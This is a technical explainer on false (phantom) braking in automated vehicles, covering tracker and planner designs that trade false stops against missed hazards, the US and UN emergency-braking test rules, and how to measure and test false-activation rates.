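The assumption of independent errors is also unrealistic. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that detectors repeat their mistakes when the input looks similar, so errors in nearby frames are highly correlated. A shadow misread for one second produces ten detections in a row and passes the rule at the third. If a detector were wrong in 5% of frames and all its false detections came in one-second runs like this, 5% of windows would pass instead of 0.12%, and the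 rule would only delay the false braking by 0.2 s.

*MirrorGuard* (2026) demonstrates this weakness with mirrors, which can make a lidar detect an object that isn't there. Autoware's standard tracker accepted the phantom as a car on most of the simulated drives along a straight route, but on none of them when MirrorGuard removed the false lidar points before detection. Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in its path, whatever its class, so a phantom can cause a stop without being classified as a car.

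Correlated errors also affect how long a tracker should keep a real object. In an example from Motro and Ghosh, a tracker assigns a 99.9% probability that a car exists, and then the detector misses the car for three frames in a row. If the tracker models misses as independent, at a rate of 5%, the probability falls to 11%. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%. This helps the tracker keep a real car but, like any longer memory, also makes it keep a phantom for longer.

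### When the class keeps changing

A tracker can accumulate evidence about an object's class instead of replacing the class in every frame. Motro and Ghosh's tracker estimates an object's class along with its location, shape and motion, and they describe updating these estimates with Bayes' rule.

Suppose a detector names the correct class 70% of the time and each of two wrong classes 15% of the time. If the tracker starts with no preference, its beliefs about a person pushing a bicycle might develop like this:

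| Frame | Detector's class | Pedestrian | Bicycle | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bicycle | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 3 | Pedestrian | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| 4 | Other | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | Pedestrian | 92% | 4% | 4% |

The detector's label changed three times, but after the tie in the second frame, "pedestrian" remained the most probable class. A planner can also use the probabilities directly. After two frames, a 45% chance of a pedestrian is a good reason to prepare for someone crossing.

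The drawback is that the tracker becomes slow to change an object's class. After ten detections of an object as a bicycle, it takes ten as a pedestrian to make the two classes equally likely again. Designers can shorten this delay by capping the probability the tracker assigns to any class, although the class will then switch back and forth more often.

An even simpler design keeps an object's motion history when its class changes. The tracker stores position and speed separately from class, so a new class doesn't erase them. Uber adopted this design after its software repeatedly discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions in Tempe.

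The predicted path can still jump when the class changes, because a pedestrian and a cyclist at the same position and speed may be heading for different places. The stored history can also be wrong if the tracker has linked two different objects, such as a post and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it. The tracker then assigns the post's record of standing still to the pedestrian. A sudden change in size or position along with the change of class would be a reason to start a new track.

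### Hysteresis

In the first section's example, a dark patch under a bridge scored between 0.33 and 0.37, so it kept crossing the threshold of 0.35. Hysteresis prevents this by using a higher threshold to accept an object than to keep it. If the software accepts objects at 0.40 and drops them below 0.30, the patch never enters the object list. But a single frame at 0.41 would add it, and its usual scores would then keep it there. Hysteresis can therefore turn a flickering phantom into a steady one, which makes the unwanted braking worse.

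Some trackers apply hysteresis to the number of detections. The tracker in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) requires a larger number of recent detections to accept or confirm a track than to keep it. Other trackers apply hysteresis to the detection score. According to *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024), SimpleTrack uses a low-scoring detection to maintain an existing track when no high-scoring detection matches it.

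Hysteresis also works for choosing between paths. The planner in the steering example kept switching between two paths whose scores were only 0.02 apart. If it switched only when the new path scored at least 0.05 better, small changes in the scores would no longer move the target path by 3 m. The planner would have to drop this margin when the current path became dangerous, or it would stay on that path for too long.

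An emergency braking system might start braking when the time to collision falls below 1.2 s and release the brakes only when it rises above 2 s. This stops the brakes from pumping on and off around a single limit, but a false trigger could then slow the car for longer.

### Softer and staged braking

In the earlier calculation, with a jerk limit of 10 m/s³, a 0.3 s phantom slowed the car by 0.9 m/s. Halving the limit to 5 m/s³ halves that loss. But for a phantom that lasts 1.5 s or longer, the lower limit doesn't change the speed lost. Braking builds up more slowly but also eases off more slowly, so a two-second phantom still slows the car by 15 m/s.

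The same jerk limit also delays full braking when the hazard is real. A car that brakes from 30 m/s at up to 7.5 m/s² stops in about 71 m with a limit of 10 m/s³, and in about 82 m with a limit of 5 m/s³. The car could hit someone in those extra 11 m. Designers can set a low limit for ordinary braking and a high one for emergencies, but the high limit will then also apply when a phantom looks like an emergency.

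With staged braking, the car slows gently for an unconfirmed object and brakes harder once the tracker confirms it. Suppose a stationary object appears ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, and confirmation takes 0.5 s. The table shows the steady deceleration the car needs to stop in time.

| Distance when the object appears | Full response at once | After waiting 0.5 s | After 0.5 s of braking at 2 m/s² |
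|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 5.0 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² |
| 60 m | 7.5 m/s² | 10.0 m/s² | 9.3 m/s² |

If the object is false, the gentle braking has slowed the car by only 1 m/s, or about 2 mph. At 90 m this is a good compromise, because the car can still stop comfortably within the grip of its tyres. At 60 m, stopping after the gentle braking would take nearly all the grip available on dry asphalt, so the planner should brake harder from the start.

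The gentle braking stage also needs a time limit. At 2 m/s², a car loses 10 mph in 2.2 s, which is within the range drivers reported in the Tesla inquiry. By contrast, Uber's action suppression in Tempe withheld emergency braking for one second.

### Planning for both possibilities

Contingency planning makes this compromise explicit. The planner prepares one plan in case the detected object is real and another in case the detection is false, and both plans must begin with the same action. The car carries out only that shared action, then replans with newer data.

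*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts methods by whether the planner has already identified the situation it is in. For example, a driver in the next lane may have decided to cut in, decided to stay there, or not decided yet. An uncertain detection creates a similar problem, because the car has to act before it can confirm whether the object exists.

Taş and Stiller (2020), in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, apply the idea directly to phantom objects. Their planner minimises

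w_A × J_A + w_B × J_B,

where J_A is the cost of a plan that ignores the object and J_B is the cost of a plan that treats it as real. The costs include jumps in acceleration. The weights depend on the object's probability of existing and the detector's error rates, so the car reacts more strongly as the object becomes more likely.

In a simplified version, the penalty for each plan rises with the square of the difference between the shared braking and the braking that plan would prefer. If the plan that assumes no object prefers no braking and the plan that assumes a real object prefers b, the best shared braking is p × b, where p is the probability that the object exists.

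A car travelling at 30 m/s toward a stationary object 100 m ahead needs constant braking, b, of 4.5 m/s² to stop before reaching it. If the planner multiplies b by p, the probability it assigns to the object, then at a p of 0.2 the car starts by braking at 0.9 m/s². If p varies between 0.1 and 0.3, braking varies between 0.45 and 1.35 m/s². A planner that accepted or rejected the object outright could jump between 0 and 4.5 m/s².

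Taş and Stiller also require that the car be able to stop before reaching the object after carrying out the shared action, however unlikely the object is. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs about 56 m to stop from 30 m/s, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up. Coasting through a half-second shared action adds 15 m, so the planner can ignore a doubtful object for that long only if the object is more than about 71 m away. A phantom that first appears at 50 m still triggers full braking.

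The method also doubles the number of values the planner must optimise, because it plans for two cases. It depends on a reliable probability estimate. If the software assigns a 95% probability to a shadow being a car, the planner will brake almost as hard as it would for a real car. Taş and Stiller report no driving tests, so the size of the benefit in traffic is unknown.

Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) tested a related approach in *Driving Through Ghosts*. They trained a planner on an overhead map that showed each object with its confidence score, so the planner could learn which detections to ignore. It learned by imitating a simulated driver that had data on which objects were real. They tested the planner in a simulated town with false objects that typically lasted two or three frames.

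| Planner | Average speed | Average jerk | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has perfect information | 4.2 | 20.5 | 0% |
| Treats every detection as real | 3.2 | 24.1 | 0% |
| Discards low-scoring detections | 4.0 | 20.6 | 5% |
| Uses the confidence scores | 4.2 | 20.4 | 5% |

The planner that used confidence scores drove about as fast and as smoothly as one with perfect information. A simple threshold worked nearly as well, but in this test the designers knew exactly how the scores were distributed. When they shifted the distribution, the threshold planner slowed a little more, to an average of 3.9, while the confidence-score planner still averaged 4.2.

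The planner that reacted to every false object was slow and jerky but had no collisions. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that there were too few collisions to show a difference in safety, but smoother driving isn't necessarily safer. Their simulation also gave false objects lower scores on average than real ones. A shadow with a high score could mislead a planner that uses these scores as easily as any other planner.

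### The driver and a separate emergency brake

With ACC braking capped at 3.5 m/s², as in the earlier example, a driver who presses the accelerator after one second loses about 8 mph. Driver override works against steady errors as well as flicker, because the driver can see that the shadow is not an obstacle.

Letting drivers override braking also lets them cancel braking they need, for example because they haven't noticed a pedestrian. A designer can require a firmer press to override emergency braking than cruise control, but this makes false emergency braking harder to stop.

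A separate automatic emergency braking (AEB) system can act as a backup, so the main system can respond more gently to doubtful objects. The AEB will still brake if one proves to be real and dangerously close. It needs strict triggers so that it doesn't add many false stops of its own.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests such a backup in simulation. The backup is meant mainly for objects that suddenly enter the car's path. Once an object has been visible for three scans, the fast trigger no longer applies, and braking generally requires urgent readings in several consecutive scans. The designers expect the main system to be dealing with the object by then.

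When objects crossed the car's path, the backup braked falsely in 799 of 71,497 trials that needed no braking (1.1%). It missed about a quarter of the cases where braking could have prevented a collision, braking in 26,276 of 34,663. That miss rate may be acceptable for a last resort, but only if the main system catches most of those cases.

The backup did much better behind a braking vehicle, missing only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. The misses occurred when the car approached a stopped vehicle at low speed. Only 18 trials in this test required no braking. False braking occurred in four of them, but 18 trials are too few to estimate a rate.

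A separate automatic emergency braking (AEB) system makes it safer to design a main system that waits before braking or brakes gently, but it doesn't stop the main system from braking for a phantom. The two should also use different sensors or software where possible, since a shadow that causes a false detection in one camera network may cause one in another.

The table lists the main designs in the order in which they act.

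| Stage | Design | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Corrections from past frames (OccLinker) | Recovers objects that are briefly hidden | 0.01 s per frame; slightly lower accuracy for moving objects in one test |
| Perception | Short gap-filling (Albireo) | Bridges misses of up to two frames | Keeps confirmed false objects longer |
| Perception | Second look at objects that affect braking | Corrects errors caused by low resolution | Extra detector passes; slightly more missed braking than whole-image detection |
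| Tracking | Confirmation in three of five frames | Blocks most isolated false detections | At least 0.2 s of delay at ten frames a second |
| Tracking | Accumulated class beliefs | Stops one frame from changing the class | Slow to correct a class that was wrong for many frames |
| Tracking | Motion history kept across classes | Preserves the speed estimate | Carries over false history if the tracker has linked two objects |
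| Tracking and planning | Hysteresis | Stops switching around a threshold | Can make a false object or a poor plan persist |
| Planning | Gentle braking before confirmation | Limits the speed lost to brief phantoms | Harder braking later if the object is real |
| Planning | Contingency planning | Matches the response to the object's probability | Twice as many values to optimise; needs reliable probabilities |
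| Control | Jerk limit | Softens the response to brief errors | Longer stopping distance |
| Driver | Accelerator override | Ends false braking of any cause | Can cancel necessary braking; needs an attentive driver |
| Backup | Separate AEB with strict triggers | Lets the main system respond more gently | Adds some false braking and misses some hazards |

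## How much false braking is acceptable, and how is it tested?

Neither the US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) nor the UN regulation used in many other countries sets a maximum rate of false braking per kilometre. Both test for it only in a few chosen situations. Carmakers therefore mostly decide for themselves how much false braking to accept in exchange for catching more real hazards.

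### Most activations can be false

Real emergencies are rare, so even a very reliable system can brake falsely more often than correctly. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once in 100,000 km and brakes falsely once in 10,000 km. Over 100,000 km it brakes correctly once and falsely ten times, so 10 of 11 activations, or about 91%, are false. At 100 km/h and ten frames a second, the software processes 3.6 million frames in 10,000 km, so even this rate allows only one false activation per 3.6 million frames.

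Whether it is tolerable for 91% of activations to be false depends on how much harm a false activation does. Cruise's robotaxis had ten crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events, or about one in 760. At that rate, the ten false activations would cause 0.013 crashes, while the correct one might prevent one. But many of Cruise's stops may have been justified, and a driver behind can more easily anticipate a stop that has a visible reason, so false activations may cause crashes more often than this rate suggests.

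The Nissan and Honda complaints give a much higher figure, about one alleged crash for every 60 complaints. At that rate, ten false activations would cause 0.17 crashes. This rate is probably far too high, because people who crash are more likely to complain than people who are only startled. By contrast, ODI judged the demonstrated hazard of the cruise-control slowdowns in the Tesla inquiry to be low.

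In this example, the system prevents more crashes than it causes, even on the pessimistic figure. Drivers switching it off could do more harm than the false braking itself. If one in five did so, the system would prevent 0.2 fewer crashes per 100,000 km across the fleet, slightly more than the 0.17 that false braking would cause. The one in five is an assumption, and drivers also switch systems off for other reasons.

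The example's rates are also invented. The Model 3 in the IIHS road test slowed unexpectedly about once every 24 km, but that was one car using cruise control, and AEB should activate much less often. In November 2026, NHTSA was still asking for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

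### Why a stricter rule could cause more false braking

A car travelling at speed v and decelerating at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop before a stationary vehicle. It would cover that distance in v/(2a) seconds at its current speed, so this is the latest time to collision at which braking can still prevent a crash. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², the limit is 0.7 s at 40 km/h, 1.4 s at 80 km/h and 1.7 s at 100 km/h. A system that has to avoid crashes at twice the speed must start braking twice as early, when the vehicle ahead might still turn off or the driver might still steer around it.

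The US standard requires a car to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. The UN regulation requires full avoidance only up to about 40 km/h and allows a collision at reduced speed above that. In the rulemaking record, NHTSA (2024) reports that Porsche and Volkswagen expected the higher US speeds to cause more premature or unnecessary braking. Honda and Bosch doubted that current sensors could distinguish objects far enough ahead to avoid both crashes and false alarms.

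The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, also argued that AEB would have to brake before drivers had a chance to steer. It estimated that drivers typically react before the time to collision falls to 1.7 s. At 80 km/h the system can wait until about 1.4 s, or perhaps 1.6 s if braking force needs time to build up. A typical driver would therefore have started to react shortly before the system braked. NHTSA replied that a driver who has been inattentive until the last moment is unlikely to steer safely.

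NHTSA's main evidence that the standard is achievable comes from tests of a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid. The car avoided stopped and slower vehicles at every required speed, and its worst result was a few impacts at around 5 km/h when the car ahead braked hard. The tests are good evidence that a production car can brake early enough, but they provide little evidence of how often it brakes unnecessarily. Measuring that requires long drives on ordinary roads.

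NHTSA observes that carmakers now seem to limit false positives mainly by weakening AEB at higher speeds. The rule carmakers prefer would require full crash avoidance only at speeds up to 40 km/h. Only about 1% of deaths in rear-end crashes occur on roads with limits that low, so the rule would leave most of the deadly crashes to weaker braking.

Ford offered the only direct estimate of the rear-end risk in this exchange, citing an internal study with randomly selected drivers in Germany. In that study, rear-end crashes increased when AEB activated at speed differences above 60 km/h. Ford supplied no data, and NHTSA couldn't find or evaluate the study.

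### The US tests: a steel plate and two parked cars

The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), includes two tests for false activation, described in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. In both tests, the car approaches at 80 km/h in daylight.

- In the steel-plate test, the car drives over a plate 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick, of the kind that covers holes at roadworks. The plate reflects radar strongly but is no obstacle.
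- In the pass-through test, the car drives between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 m apart. It fails if it brakes hard because it has placed one of them in its path.

Testers run each test with and without manual braking. In the runs with braking, they brake 1.1 s before the car would reach the plate or the dummy cars, hard enough to slow it at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²). These runs check whether the system wrongly adds force to a driver's ordinary braking.

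The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the peak deceleration. The milder slowdowns in the Tesla inquiry, at about 1.5 m/s², would pass. NHTSA's *Test Track Procedures for Heavy-Vehicle Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking* uses the same two scenes but is stricter, counting even a warning as a false positive.

The tests also leave out most of the conditions that drivers and manufacturers have blamed for false braking. FMVSS 127 excludes overhead structures, precipitation, fog and driving towards or away from a low sun. The tests therefore don't cover the overpasses in the Nissan case, and they include nothing designed to cast a shadow across the lane. Truck drivers have reported false activations at overpass shadows and at guardrails on bends, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*.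 NHTSA has been investigating false braking in some Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints, some about trucks that stopped completely in their lane.

The two false-activation tests also stop at 80 km/h, although automatic emergency braking (AEB) must work at up to 145 km/h when there is a vehicle ahead. The Department of Transportation discussed alternatives in its 2023 proposal but kept the two tests in the final standard.

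False braking will matter more once the standard applies, because carmakers will no longer be able to let ordinary drivers switch AEB off, except in narrow cases such as tow mode and low-range four-wheel drive. Drivers will keep the benefit of AEB, but those whose cars keep braking for shadows will have to tolerate the false braking until the carmaker fixes the software.

### When the US standard takes effect

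The compliance date is still 1 September 2029, or a year later for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving these dates to 1 September 2031 and 2032. The change becomes law only if the agency adopts a final rule after public comment, although its press release has "Extends" in the headline and Land Line reports the new dates as settled.

NHTSA justified the proposal with preliminary tests in which 2025 models missed hazards, struggling to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The industry also complains about false braking. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the head of the Alliance said the standard would make cars drive unpredictably and erratically unless it was substantially changed.

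The Alliance sued over the rule in January 2025. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that the court paused the case the next month at the government's request while the department reviewed the rule. They also cite NHTSA's estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries each year.

### UN Regulation 152

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) covers automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars and light vans. Regulators took its original false-reaction scenarios from the rule for heavy highway vehicles. Japan objected that nobody had verified that these scenarios suited light vehicles in cities, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan also questioned a ban on collision warnings when no collision is imminent.

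An amendment that took effect on 30 September 2021 revised the scenarios, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* records. They now cover four situations:

- turning at a junction near an oncoming car that is waiting to turn
- following a car that turns off the road
- driving round a tight bend with a guard rail and a stationary object beyond it
- changing lanes at roadworks

These situations resemble everyday driving much more than a steel plate does. Under the regulation, the carmaker explains how its system avoids false reactions and supplies evidence, which can include simulations. The testing body can ask for a demonstration. There is no fixed allowance like the 0.25 g in the US standard. This approach can cover more situations than two track tests, but the result depends heavily on the carmaker's evidence and how closely the testing body examines it.

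India has followed the UN model. AISC's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System (AEBS)* (2026) refers to Regulation 152 and has its own appendix of false-reaction scenarios.

### What a clean test proves

A few staged runs can reveal a steady error but will usually miss an intermittent one. A car that always mistakes the steel plate for an obstacle fails on the first run, but if it makes that mistake on 5% of runs, there is only a 19% chance of seeing it at least once in four runs.

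The same arithmetic limits what a clean result proves. If an error occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence limit on p, which is about 3/n for large n. That limit is 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. After four clean runs, the exact limit is 53%.

The rule also works for distance on ordinary roads:

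| False activation rate to rule out | Distance needed with no false activation | Driving time at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 km | 30,000 km | 300 hours |
| One per 100,000 km | 300,000 km | 3,000 hours |
| One per million km | 3 million km | 30,000 hours |

A single false activation raises the first distance to about 47,000 km. The formula also assumes that runs are independent and representative of normal driving. Three hundred passes over the same plate on one afternoon mostly test one scene under one lighting condition, and 300,000 km of driving in a sunny state provides little evidence of how the system performs in snow. New perception software can introduce new errors, so evidence from the old version doesn't fully apply to it.

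Some faults, like the one in Tesla's 2021 recall, depend on the state of the computer. FMVSS 127 requires at least a minute of driving before a test, so a fault that clears within that minute won't appear. Staged tests are still worth running because they concentrate on scenes likely to cause trouble. But they work best for checking known errors. Estimating how often unknown errors occur takes much more driving, or replays of many recorded drives.

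### Hazards without a broken part

A camera network that mistakes a shadow for a car may be working as designed. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers this kind of hazard, which comes from design limits or foreseeable misuse. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers component faults and would more naturally apply to Tesla's chip-communication fault.

ISO 21448 requires developers to describe what the function should do, identify how it could cause harm, and find the weaknesses and road conditions that could cause that harm. They must then improve the design, test it against the known conditions and search for unknown ones. Before release they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and afterwards they must keep monitoring the cars. The standard doesn't set an acceptable number of false stops, so developers have to choose one and defend it.

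A perception error alone is usually not enough to cause harm. Salay and colleagues consider the driving situation, the sequence of errors and the reactions of other road users together. Because a single bad frame may be harmless, they describe errors as patterns over time, such as a detector missing objects within 20 m in at least 30% of frames.

The same method works for phantom braking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a one-second phantom appears every 10,000 km, another car is following dangerously closely 5% of the time, and one in ten of those encounters ends in a crash. Phantom braking would then cause one crash every 10,000 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 2 million km. Developers would have to measure the real values. Salay and colleagues count only errors that can lead to a crash, so a phantom slowdown that merely annoys the driver would need a separate limit.

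A hazard analysis lists possible deviations and follows each one through to a test. One row might look like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Effect on control | Hazard | Safeguard | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object class changes between frames | Training data contain few people pushing bicycles, and poor light keeps the scores of two classes close | Predicted path switches, so planned braking comes and goes | Late braking for a person who is crossing, or hard braking for one who is waiting | Keep motion history across classes and accumulate evidence about the class | Replay both scenes while forcing the class to change every 0.3 s |

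The test should include both a pedestrian who crosses and one who waits at the kerb, because software that treats every doubtful object as a pedestrian about to cross would stop for the first but also brake for the second. A sensible pass condition for the crossing scene is that the car stops in time. In the waiting scene, changes in how the software classifies the person should add only a small amount of braking, say no more than 0.5 m/s², compared with a run in which the classification stays correct.

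### Measuring stability during development

Developers usually compare detectors by average precision, which combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are false. The score pools detections from a set of frames and doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so ten errors count the same whether they are scattered or in a row.

The table compares how much speed a car loses with three detectors that each report a false object in ten frames of the same drive, with identical scores. These losses are based on the earlier example, in which the car brakes at 7.5 m/s².

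| How the ten false frames fall | Times a false object appears | Total speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate frames | 10 | 1 m/s (2 mph) |
| Two runs of five | 2 | 5 m/s (11 mph) |
| One run of ten | 1 | 7.5 m/s (17 mph) |

Developers can detect flicker by counting class changes per minute and track breaks, in which the software loses an object and starts a new track for it. Both counts take little effort, and developers can make rough ones from unlabelled recordings. They should divide each count by the number of objects in view, since a busy street will otherwise look worse than an empty highway.

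But the table also shows that counting flicker is a poor measure of phantom braking, although it helps engineers find unstable detections. The detector with the fewest appearances causes the most braking, and a completely steady error produces no track breaks or class changes.

A more direct measure is how much an error changes the planned braking. Engineers can measure this with the same kind of planner rerun they use to trace a false braking event. If the planner plans to brake at 4 m/s² with the recorded objects and not at all with the corrected ones, the error is serious, even if it was brief. If the planned braking is the same in both cases, the error had no effect at that moment. Adding up the difference over time gives an estimate of the speed lost.

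This comparison catches both steady errors and flicker, whether they add unnecessary braking or remove necessary braking. It takes more work, because someone has to establish what was on the road. The result also applies only to the planner tested. If that planner ignores stationary objects, the comparison will miss stopped cars that the detector falsely reports, and these will cause phantom braking if a later version starts to respond to them. Developers therefore still need the detector's own scores and the flicker counts, but planned braking is the better basis for deciding which errors to fix first.
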